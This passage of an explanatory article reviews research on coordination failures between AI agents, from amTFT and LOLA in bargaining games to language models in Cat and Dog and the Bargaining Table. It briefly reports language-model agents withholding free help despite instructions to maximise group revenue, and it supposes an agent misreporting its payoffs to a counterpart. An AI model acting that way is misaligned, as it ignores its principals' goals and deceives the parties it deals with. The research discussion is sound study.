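| **Matrix game** | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
| **Game on a grid** | Coin Game | Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game |

In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Two agents that grab every coin average 0 points, so they do better if each takes only its own colour.

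The asymmetric bargaining version puts two coins on the grid at once. The agents can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it at the same time. Only the agent whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can collect it. The agents get the highest total reward if they always go for the Cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more than the other. An egalitarian rule lets the agent that benefits less take a Disagreement coin from time to time without retaliation. A utilitarian rule doesn't allow this, so an agent that follows it may treat the same move as theft.

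To compare results across games, Stastny and colleagues needed a measure that didn't favour one norm. For a pair of policies π, a set W of welfare functions and a disagreement outcome d, they calculated

score(π) = the highest value, over all w in W, of (w(π) − w(d)) / (w\* − w(d)),

where w\* is the highest value of w that any pair of policies can reach. The calculation is easy to follow in the asymmetric matrix game if W contains the utilitarian and egalitarian functions. Always playing B scores 5/5 = 1 by the utilitarian function, always playing S scores 2/2 = 1 by the egalitarian one, and constant mismatches score 0. Two agents can thus get full marks under either norm. A fair coin between B and S would score only 0.9, although it is also Pareto-optimal, so the measure slightly undervalues compromises.

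### Results in self-play and cross-play

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from different training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, pairing agents from different runs lowered scores slightly when they had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones.

An earlier working draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, gives exact payoffs for the asymmetric matrix game. These are the averages per round for amTFT over 40 training runs:

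| Pair of amTFT agents | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The dramatic result in the last row is not surprising, because an agent trained to play B and an agent trained to play S will always get nothing if neither can change its norm. The result confirms that the method works as described, but it is little evidence of how often real agents would end up in that position.

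LOLA is more informative here because it isn't given a preferred outcome. In self-play, almost all runs settled near one of three results: always B, always S, or alternating between them, which gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5). Across the self-play runs, payoffs averaged 2.69 for Agent 1 and 1.34 for Agent 2. They fell by about half, to 1.30 and 0.70, in 40 randomly chosen pairs of agents from different runs. A method that reliably learns to cooperate in self-play can therefore produce agents that often fail to cooperate with agents from other runs.

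This failure is less clearly a disagreement about norms. Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA would also fail in the symmetric version of the game, where every impartial welfare function recommends the same fair coin flip. LOLA agents that fail to coordinate there simply lack a shared convention. The same could be true in the asymmetric game, where the LOLA agents' welfare functions are only labels for their outcomes.

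In the asymmetric Coin Game, amTFT agents classified some of their partner's moves as defection and punished them, although the partner was maximising an impartial welfare function. This happened much more when a utilitarian agent played one role and an inequity-averse agent played the other than when they switched roles. The pairs scored 0.12 in the first arrangement and 0.92 in the second, which is almost as much as the 0.95 scored by two inequity-averse agents from different runs.

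The rules of the game suggest an explanation. In the bad arrangement, the agent that benefits less from the Cooperation coin was probably the inequity-averse one, so it took Disagreement coins that its partner's utilitarian norm didn't allow. In the good arrangement, the agent that benefits more would have let its partner take those coins, but the partner didn't take them under its own norm. The debit grows only when a partner takes more than expected, so an agent that takes less than expected isn't punished. In the matrix game, by contrast, any mismatch gives a reward of 0, so the agents got 0 in both arrangements.

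### Discarded runs and known rewards

Stastny and colleagues left some training runs out of their results. In the asymmetric matrix game, they discarded utilitarian amTFT agents that had learned to play S instead of B with their own partners. A company could do the same, because the error shows up in self-play. But keeping those agents would have added mismatches between agents meant to share a norm, so the small loss in same-norm pairs is probably an underestimate. In the asymmetric Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues also discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent became competent at picking up coins.

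The LOLA results from that game provide almost no evidence about normative disagreement, because most of the policies were egalitarian. To have two groups to compare, Stastny and colleagues labelled the policies slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". Pairs from different groups did little worse than pairs from the same group, as one would expect when the groups hardly differ.

All the agents also had accurate knowledge of each other's rewards. The exact version of LOLA needs this during training, and amTFT needs it during play as well, to calculate the debit. This assumption makes the experiments less realistic, since companies usually have reasons to hide what a deal is worth to them, but it also means that the failures can't be due to one agent misjudging the other's rewards. With hidden rewards, an agent would have an even harder time telling whether a partner was cheating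 or following a different norm.

### What permanent punishment can do

Stastny and colleagues also prove that disagreement can leave both agents with very low payoffs. Their Proposition 1 uses the minimax payoff, the most an agent can get when its partner chooses the action that limits it most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this payoff is 20 for each agent.

The proposition concerns two welfare functions, w and w′, and makes these assumptions:

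- The agents repeat the same one-round game, which is an asymmetric bargaining problem.
- For each welfare function, some equilibrium without any randomness maximises it.
- If one agent follows the equilibrium for w and the other follows the one for w′, some other outcome is better for both.
- Each agent's minimax payoff is lower than its payoff from the equilibrium it prefers.

Under these assumptions, some policies maximise w and w′ in self-play, but when they are paired with each other, each agent gets at most its minimax payoff from some point on.

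The construction adds one instruction to each policy: if the partner ever departs from the expected moves, switch permanently to the action that most limits the partner's payoff. Two agents with the same norm never trigger this instruction, so their policies remain optimal. If Agent 1 follows w and Agent 2 follows w′, their equilibria eventually prescribe different moves. The first time this happens, at least one agent sees an unexpected move and starts punishing. The punished agent can now get at most its minimax payoff. Its own norm would have given it more, so play must also depart from that norm, and the agent detects this and starts punishing too. From then on, each agent holds the other to its minimax payoff or less.

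In the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, the minimax payoffs are 2 for Agent 1 and 1 for Agent 2. Agent 1 limits Agent 2's payoff most by playing B, and Agent 2 limits Agent 1's most by playing S. If Agent 1 follows the utilitarian rule and Agent 2 the egalitarian one, they already play these actions, and each gets 0, which is below both minimax payoffs. Punishing the other agent therefore looks the same as continuing to follow one's own rule.

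Much of this result depends on the punishment being permanent. The proposition shows that policies that punish permanently exist, but not that training tends to find them, and amTFT itself punishes only for a limited time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, both agents could instead be aggressive for three rounds after each violation and then start afresh, provided Agent 1 accepts those rounds as punishment and not as a new offence. Play would then repeat every seven rounds, with three friendly rounds, one in which only Agent 1 is aggressive, and three in which both are. Agent 1 would average about 28.6 and Agent 2 about 21.4, compared with 20 each under permanent punishment. The shorter punishment recovers part of the loss, but the agents still do worse than under either norm.

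Stastny and colleagues also state a more general bound, that an agent in cross-play can't get more than the smaller of its payoffs under the two norms. This is too strong. Their equilibrium argument shows only that the agent can't get more than it would under its partner's norm, because otherwise it would gain by departing from that norm when both were following it. The agent can still get more than it would under its own norm. Suppose the payoffs in the asymmetric game are changed to (3, 0.5) when Agent 1 plays S and Agent 2 plays B. Both matching outcomes are still equilibria, but if Agent 1 is egalitarian and Agent 2 is utilitarian, Agent 1 gets 3, where its own norm would have given it only 2. The stated bound does hold when each agent follows the norm that favours it. The weaker bound always holds for these equilibria, so an agent facing a partner that won't change would do at least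 as well by adopting the partner's norm from the start.

### Detecting defection when behaviour is random

Proposition 1 assumes that agents can recognise a departure immediately. If policies involve randomness, an agent has to judge whether a series of moves is suspicious. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) built agents that make this judgement while both sides are still learning. Each agent compares two models of its partner's moves. In the first, the partner is learning to maximise the shared welfare function by an approved method. The second is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. If the second model fits clearly better, the agent punishes its partner for one episode of 20 steps.

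These agents cooperated in self-play in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, but their test for defection would also tend to flag a partner that was sincerely maximising a different welfare function. Clifton and Riché accept that principals must coordinate on a welfare function and on a class of learning methods. Agents that share both can still raise false alarms. In the Coin Game, several equally short paths may lead to the same coin, and small differences in how two agents rate those paths could look like defection. Clifton and Riché therefore treated nearly equal moves as equal in their calculation.

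They also let agents announce when they were punishing. An agent that received this announcement didn't punish in return and didn't count its partner's punishing moves as evidence of defection. This would interrupt the chain of retaliation in round 5 of the earlier example, although Agent 1 would still be aggressive again four rounds after play resumed. Agents would also have to trust the announcement, which a defector could falsely make.

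### Later work on learning agents

Later experiments complicate the contrast between the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cross-play went well, and bargaining games, where it didn't. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) paired agents trained by different methods for influencing a partner's learning, in a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma played on a grid. Two agents trained with the SHAPER method averaged about 16.5 points each, and two trained with M-FOS about 16.3, but a SHAPER agent paired with an M-FOS agent got only 7.3 points to its partner's 5.1. With agents trained by a third method, GS, SHAPER agents got 28.6 points to their partners' 20.2, while two GS agents together got 0. Each figure is an average over only five training runs, but the results show that agents can fail together even when a game has one obvious form of cooperation, and that a mixed pair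 can do better than a matched one.

Game theory doesn't guarantee success in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. Its repeated version has many equilibria, and as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out, policies from different equilibria usually don't cooperate with each other. Stastny and colleagues' agents did well because their training runs found compatible equilibria, and other methods may not.

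To explain why LOLA agents clash, *COLA* (2022) describes them as "arrogant", because each assumes that it can steer a naive partner without having to adapt in return. This assumption is false when both agents use LOLA. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) connects this with the Stackelberg strategy from economics, in which an agent chooses the action that would give it the highest payoff if its partner saw the action first and then gave its best reply. The paper shows that LOLA and several related methods approximate this strategy. It calls a game non-coincidental if two agents that both use the Stackelberg strategy don't end up in an equilibrium.

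The asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky fits this definition. Agent 1 would choose B, expecting Agent 2 to follow, for a payoff of 4. Agent 2 would choose S, expecting Agent 1 to follow, for a payoff of 2. Both would then get 0. This calculation doesn't involve fairness, which supports the view that LOLA's failures come at least partly from incompatible attempts to lead.

Levi and colleagues propose that an agent should learn which welfare function to use. Their method tries different functions across episodes and gradually favours those that have worked well against the current partner. In self-play, both agents did better than with earlier methods, and the method still did well against naive learners. This extends Stastny and colleagues' work by letting an agent change its welfare function. But finding a good function takes many episodes with the same partner, which two companies negotiating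 a single contract may not have.

A more direct test would place trained agents with partners whose conventions they did not help form. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of tests for multi-agent learning, includes several such scenarios for a version of Bach or Stravinsky. In one, all the unfamiliar partners prefer Bach, even those whose rewards favour Stravinsky. In others, the partners alternate between the two options, playing each twice before switching.

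Training with varied partners may also help. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a mixture of other learning agents and partners with randomly chosen fixed strategies. To do well, they had to work out within an episode what kind of partner they faced and adjust to it, which the agents in the asymmetric matrix game could not do. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. But the same experiments show that their ability to adjust can be exploited. Another agent trained against one of them learned to extort a larger share of the reward.

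## Incompatible norms and conventions among language-model agents

The learning agents described so far started from random parameters and learned to cooperate in one game. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, begin with much more in common. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of human writing, which cover conventions such as queuing, tipping and splitting the bill. The models can also be given the rules of a game they have never played and reason about what a partner is likely to do. Two companies that build agents on language models might therefore hope that their agents will settle on the same conventions without prior agreement.

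This hope is only partly justified. Language models do find some of the same focal points, but they also follow incompatible conventions in very simple games, and a model can fail to coordinate even with a copy of itself. There is much less evidence about whether models disagree about fairness.

### Cat and Dog

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models in nine small games. The players in these games share a single reward, so they have no conflict of interest. In one game, Cat and Dog, a player called Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog at random. A wall hides it from the other player, Bob. Alice can

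- end the game for 1 point;
- remove the wall, which costs 5 points;
- turn on a light that Bob can see, for free;
- leave the light off, also for free.

If Alice hasn't ended the game, Bob moves next. He can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and take half a point.

Removing the wall is the safe option. Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, and the pair ends up with 10 − 5 = 5 points. The light could earn them the full 10 if both knew that "on" meant a cat, or both knew that it meant a dog. If each player has a different code in mind, they lose 10.

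Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If she signals and he guesses, their expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points, which is more than 5 only if p is above three quarters. Nothing in the rules favours either code, so Alice has little reason to be that confident about a stranger. Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would be judged on how well they did with independently developed partners.

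In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, and GPT-5.2, playing Bob, gave plausible reasons for incompatible codes. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and noted that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It chose to signal anyway, reasoning that an action such as turning on a light usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that turning on the light was an active warning, so the "natural convention" was "light on = dog". It did not consider taking the half point.

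The wording of the game also affected what the models did, although the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. Translating the game into German also changed the models' choices. Schelling's respondents, too, chose differently depending on how he described the tax they had to divide.

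### Programs that work only with themselves

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that played both roles. This allows a comparison like the one between self-play and cross-play in the last section. Each of five models wrote six programs for Cat and Dog, with these average scores:

| Model that wrote the program | Program paired with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
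|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Nearly every program did well with itself, but pairs of programs from different models averaged −0.51, although any pair could have scored 5 by removing the wall. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each seemed to have a consistent convention, since their programs worked well with others from the same model but not with those from other models. The other three models' programs did not share a single convention even within the same model. The middle column is based on only three pairs per model, so the differences between those three models may be due to chance.

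Many programs tried to find a code by ordering the animals and the bulb's states. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant a cat. Alphabetical order could also fail if one company's agent worked in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Ordering worked much better in a similar game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed. The first player held a card numbered 1 or 2 and had to tell the second player which it was by playing A or C. Nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points out of 10. The safe option was worth 8, so the models' shared background gained them about 1.5 points that an agent without it would have had to forgo.

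The same habit lowered scores in the original version of Tiny Hanabi, where the only code that always earns 10 is A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs used the alphabetical code anyway, and the average across models was 6.48. Models also differed when the payoffs favored one option and the description highlighted another. In a game with several levers, one lever had the highest payoff, 1.01, and another carried a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs and Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff, although either rule would work if every program used it.

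### Failing with a copy

A company might try to avoid these problems by dealing only with agents built on the same model. Hayler and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which chose each action directly instead of writing a program. In seven of the nine games, both models failed to coordinate with copies of themselves too often to meet the researchers' standard for robust coordination. Failure rates in those games ranged from 9 to 22 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 4 to 53 per cent for Grok. Some of these rates count as high only because agents are expected to almost never fail at such simple games.

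The two exceptions had failure rates of 2 per cent or less. In the first, which Hayler and colleagues based on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept trying to let the other through, two agents had to swap places through a passage too narrow for both. In the second, agents had ten rounds to choose matching levers, and a pair counted as failing only if it never matched. The models matched in six or seven rounds on average, so the low failure rate overstates how well they coordinated.

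No model in these games was told that its partner was a copy. This information should help in Cat and Dog, because a model with one consistent idea of the natural code could then signal safely and earn 10. Hayler and colleagues added it and asked each model for its choice 100 times in the same situation. Once told, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw.

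A light that is on for both animals doesn't tell Bob which one it stands for. If he guesses, he is right half the time and averages zero points. GPT-5.2 may have treated the light as the obvious sign for whichever animal it saw, without accounting for what it would have done if it had seen the other. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time, but their rate fell to around 50 per cent when they saw a dog. The models behaved as if they shared a convention with their copies, even though their own choices didn't follow a consistent one.

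### More capable models and longer reasoning

More capable models do not reliably perform better. Qwen3-14B usually took the safe route, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a far larger model from the same developer, turned on the light regardless of the observation. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.2, but it removed the wall in only 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

More reasoning also had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 points at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast more likely to imagine a convention that their partner would share. But Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 0 per cent of cases at low effort and 74 per cent at high effort, and Grok 4.5 did so in 26 and 49 per cent.

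Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found no clear benefit from reasoning either. They gave models 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, each requiring a choice from a short list. One list was 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People mostly chose 2000 when guessing a partner's answer, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. This makes 1979 a good focal point for players who notice that it is prime, but few people would notice.

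Another Nottingham question offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Most people chose money, while the models' most frequent answer was chocolate. Aharon and colleagues' scores imply that two randomly chosen people trying to coordinate would give the same answer about 87 per cent of the time, and that two answers drawn from the models would match about 54 per cent of the time. Across all the questions, models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group. A shared background therefore does help, most of all when the agents have the same developer.

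### A shared text of coordination principles

If models will not find the same convention by themselves, their developers could give them the same advice in advance. Hayler and colleagues call such advice a coordination-friendly definition and wrote a short one to add to the models' instructions. It tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify such a convention, the agent should ask whether an equivalent one could replace it, or whether the players' roles could be swapped.

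Four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) played Cat and Dog in all sixteen combinations of Alice and Bob, with five games for each. Without the text, the combinations averaged between −1 and 7 points, with an overall mean of 3.3. With it, every combination scored exactly 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games was less reliable and gave a mean of 4.3.

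Only Alice needs the advice in this game. Once she removes the wall, any competent Bob will guess correctly, so a company whose agent plays Alice could adopt the advice without waiting for anyone else. A company whose agent plays Bob cannot do the same, because Bob can get at most half a point if Alice signals.

The text had costs in other games. The table shows how GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast did with copies of themselves:

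| | GPT-5.2 without text | GPT-5.2 with text | Grok without text | Grok with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog: score | 4.50 | 5.00 | −0.75 | 5.00 |
| Cat and Dog: failures | 9% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Ten-round version: score | 82.7 | 50.0 | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| Ten-round version: failures | 16% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge: failures | 10% | 10% | 14% | 30% |

In the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can learn a code from their early results and then use it to score full points. The text instead made both models take the safe route in every round, giving up much of their reward to avoid an occasional failure. In Brittle Bridge, two agents cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The advice against arbitrary roles could leave each agent waiting for the other to go first.

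Hayler and colleagues also let a language model search for a better text by trial and error. The text it found was about two thirds shorter and included an instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It improved Grok's results further but produced only modest gains between programs written by different models.

These texts would be much less useful in a bargaining problem. In the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, B gives a larger total and S gives equal shares, so neither choice is arbitrary and a rule against arbitrary conventions does not settle which to use. The game also has no option like removing the wall, so agents that refuse to rely on any convention cannot guarantee a match. Cat and Dog is also easier for the companies, because both want 5 points rather than −10 and neither loses anything to the other by adopting the text.

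### Withholding free help

Some cooperation failures between language-model agents involve no disagreement about conventions or fairness. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of one model worked on tasks that needed pieces of information held by other copies. An agent could send a piece without penalty and keep its own copy, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent could also see which agents held which pieces, so the right way to cooperate was obvious.

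A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many, and groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent as many. Across eight models, general ability barely predicted how many tasks were completed.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the environment answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent of the simple program's total, so it could request information and finish tasks. When the environment made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent. The agents did poorly because they did not send what others needed. Explicit advice about coordination might not solve this, because the agents already had a clear instruction to help. For some models, a small payment for sharing worked better.

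### Dividing discs with people

Aharon and colleagues also tested models in a game with a conflict of interest, the Bargaining Table. A blue player and an orange player each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, with several valuable discs scattered around them. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If their assignments agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of it.

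Each disc is therefore a small bargaining problem. If a disc is worth 3, both players prefer any agreement to losing 0.6, but each would rather get the 3. An obvious convention is to give each disc to the nearer player. On the first board, the discs near Blue are worth 3 and 3, and those near Orange are worth 3, 1 and 2, so the convention gives each player 6. A player who cares about equality and a player who just follows the convention would both be happy with this division, so we can't tell from this board which kind a player is.

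The partners were not other language models. Aharon and colleagues used choices that students had made in an earlier experiment, and calculated what would have happened if a language model or a fixed rule had taken one side. These are the total payoffs over ten boards when the orange player's choices came from students:

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Orange's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
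| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download, behaved much like the rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. It did better than the students, and so did its partners. Still, their combined score was only 60.8, while the discs were worth 104 points in all. That total follows from the 20.8 points each player loses when both claim everything. Each point of disputed value lowers the combined score by 1.4, which implies that the model and the students disagreed about roughly 30 per cent of the discs by value. Even the nearest-player rule led to disputes over about 26 per cent, since the students did not all follow it.

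GPT-oss-20B, a smaller version of the model, earned about as much as the larger one, but its human partners earned 18.8 points, compared with 32.0 for the larger model's partners. More reasoning again made little difference. Instructing the larger model to maximise its own payoff slightly lowered its earnings, from 28.5 to 27.3.

Claiming every disc gave Blue the highest payoff, but only because the students had chosen beforehand and could not respond. These results show that a language model can find a workable convention for dividing things with people, but not whether two models from different developers would agree on one, or whether either would follow the nearest-player rule on a board where it got much less.

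### Planning a festival with assigned values

A clash over values is the subject of an experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three language-model agents had to plan a cultural festival together, and each had instructions to represent a different community:

| Community | Main demands |
|---|---|
| East Asian | A large performance at midday and a banquet at round tables |
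| South Asian religious | Complete silence at midday, no shoes in sacred areas and strictly separate vegetarian food |
| Modern Western | Shoes for safety, consent and privacy, and a buffet |

The agents negotiated for ten rounds. After each round, a fourth agent summarised their positions, listed the conflicts and scored from 0 to 10 how close they were to a plan that everyone could accept. A run succeeded if the score ever reached 8. In half the runs the summarising agent did nothing else, and in the other half it was also instructed to suggest compromises, such as moving the performance or replacing the rule about shoes with safer flooring.

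Without mediation, one run scored above 8 at times in the last few rounds, and the other two stayed near 5. In one run, the agent for the religious community called midday silence a "spiritual necessity". The East Asian agent moved its performance from noon to 11 o'clock, but the agents did not reach a stable agreement. With mediation, all three runs improved within two or three rounds and then scored between 9 and 10.

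Each condition had only three runs. By the experiment's own measure, two of the three unmediated runs failed and none of the mediated ones did. If two of the six runs were going to fail anyway, both would be in the unmediated group by chance one time in five. The gap between the scores is larger than this comparison suggests, but a more serious problem is that the agent that proposed the compromises also judged whether they had worked. It might have favored its own proposals or mistaken a tidy written plan for agreement. Scores from someone who did not know which plans came from mediated runs would have been more convincing.

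Mediation probably helped partly because the demands could be reconciled. Silence at noon is compatible with a performance at 11, and safe flooring might satisfy both sides of the dispute about shoes. A mediator could not resolve the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky as easily, because every available division that gives one agent more gives the other less. The festival also had no payoffs, so we cannot tell how much each community gave up or whether it would have preferred no festival.

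### Whose norms are they?

Huang and colleagues told their agents what to value, so the festival shows that agents can keep to assigned values but provides little evidence about the values models have without such instructions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that much research on norms among language models has a similar limitation. Experimenters usually tell the agents what is at stake, for example by awarding points and asking them to get as many as possible, so the payoffs largely determine what the agents do.

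The experiments in this section differ in what the prompt supplied:

| Experiment | Goal given to the agents | Source of the rules they followed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Earn points together | The models | Clash of conventions |
| Festival | Plan an event | The prompt | Clash over values |
| Bargaining Table | Divide discs for points | The model and the students | Disputes over discs, with no clear test of fairness |
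| Information sharing | Maximise group revenue | Explicit instruction to cooperate | Agents withheld free help |

In Cat and Dog, the prompt gave the models a reason to coordinate but did not specify what the light meant. The models themselves came up with the idea that it stood for a cat or a dog, and a change of wording could shift that interpretation.

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm. First, the members of a group must come to behave alike. Second, their agreement must depend, or have depended in the past, on how they reward or punish one another. Third, similar groups must sometimes settle on different behaviour. A single game of Cat and Dog fails the second test because it ends with Bob's move, so there is no later round in which a player could reward or punish the other's choice. Populations of language models that repeatedly name objects can pass all three tests, but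 the experimenters supplied the points there too.

A deployed agent may have no such score. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent whose company tells it to "get a good deal", but which also tries to help the supplier's agent. How it balances the two depends partly on its training. They call the concerns a model picks up in training "emulated stakes", meaning that the model acts as if something matters to it even though nobody has attached a reward to that thing in the current task.

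Some evidence suggests that models have such tendencies. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge discuss, models often gave up a correct answer when the prompt listed several participants who all gave the same wrong one, even though nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. Further training to follow instructions reduced the effect, sharply in some models, which suggests that the effect came at least partly from the human text that models learn from first. In another experiment, by Bito and colleagues, five of six models conformed more when they had a social reason to, such as a named ballot instead of a secret one. But the other participants in these experiments were only lines of text. A tendency to conform is not itself a norm, though it could help create one if real agents rewarded it.

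Anagnou and Salge suggest looking for norms that models already have by comparing tasks that leave the model to decide what matters with matched tasks that state a payoff. They would also compare models before and after fine-tuning, and let agents reward or punish each other. They warn against relying on what agents say, because an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then continue to break it. The festival experiment is open to this objection because it scored negotiating positions and no agent had to carry out the plan.

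The same approach could test for normative disagreement directly. Models from different developers could divide the gains from a deal like the one in the asymmetric game, without being told what is fair, and then swap roles. The swap would show whether each model still follows its rule when that rule gives it a smaller share.

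## Why an agent that adapts to other norms can be exploited

In the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that always plays B and an agent that always plays S get nothing when they play each other, because neither can change its norm. A norm-adaptive agent has at least two norms and chooses between them according to how its partner behaves. Adapting prevents many failures between agents that both want a deal, but it also gives each partner a reason to insist on the norm it prefers.

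### Checking for another norm before punishing

Stastny and colleagues built a norm-adaptive agent by changing amTFT(w), the algorithm that cooperates according to one welfare function and punishes defection. The new version, amTFT(W), has a set W of welfare functions that its principal is willing to accept. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from W, either at random or in order of preference, and cooperates according to it.
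2. If the agent detects that its partner is only following a different welfare function, it draws again from W.
3. If it detects defection instead, it punishes its partner as amTFT(w) would.

An amTFT(W) agent checks whether its partner is following a different norm before it considers punishment. This matters in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, where a utilitarian amTFT(w) agent may punish an egalitarian partner for taking coins that the partner's own norm allows. An amTFT(W) agent with both welfare functions in its set can switch to the egalitarian one instead.

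The set W also limits what the agent will accept. In the earlier game, where matching on B gives payoffs of (15, 10) and matching on S gives (1, 11), no impartial welfare function recommends always playing S. If W contains only impartial functions, an agent that follows the procedure correctly will treat a partner's insistence on S as defection.

This protection depends on knowing the partner's payoffs. If Agent 2 could convince Agent 1 that Agent 2's payoff from S was 30 instead of 11, the total for S would appear to be 31, compared with 25 for B. If Agent 1 had the utilitarian function in its set, it would then accept S and receive a payoff of 1. The agents in these experiments knew each other's rewards, so this would not have worked, but two companies would usually have to rely on what the other side reported.

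The random draw in step 2 also helps two flexible agents settle on the same move. Suppose one starts with B and the other with S, and each always switches after a mismatch. They will swap moves every round and never match. If each instead draws B or S with equal probability after a mismatch, they match half the time, so after the first mismatch they mismatch only once more on average before they settle.

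### Scores with flexible partners

In the repeated asymmetric matrix game, Stastny and colleagues found that pairs of amTFT(W) agents failed to coordinate only when their sets shared no welfare function. The results in the asymmetric Coin Game were more mixed. The rows below show the set W of the agent in one role, and the columns show the set of the agent in the other. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions.

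| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pair scored 0.12, with a utilitarian agent in the row role and an inequity-averse agent in the column role. Giving both functions to the row agent raised the score to 0.91, while giving them to the column agent instead raised it to 0.69. One flexible agent can therefore recover most of the lost score, but how much depends on its role.

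Flexibility could also lower the score. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, but the score fell to 0.69 when the column agent could follow either norm, even though both agents still had the utilitarian function. This may be because the flexible agent sometimes started with the inequity-averse function and took coins, and its partner then punished it.

These scores don't show which agent adopted the other's norm. A pair can get the top score under either norm, so an agent that always adapts to its partner can score as well as one whose partner always adapts to it. To see whether flexibility benefits an agent's own principal, we have to look at each agent's payoff separately.

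### Why the partner gains by insisting

An agent's exploitability is how much a counterpart can gain, at the agent's expense, by departing from the agreement the agent aims at. Suppose Agent 1 uses policy π₁ and aims at an agreement in which Agent 2 uses π₂. The exploitability of π₁ is then the highest value of

V₂(π₁, π₂′) − V₂(π₁, π₂)

over all the policies π₂′ that leave Agent 1 worse off than the agreement does. If no such policy benefits Agent 2, the exploitability is zero.

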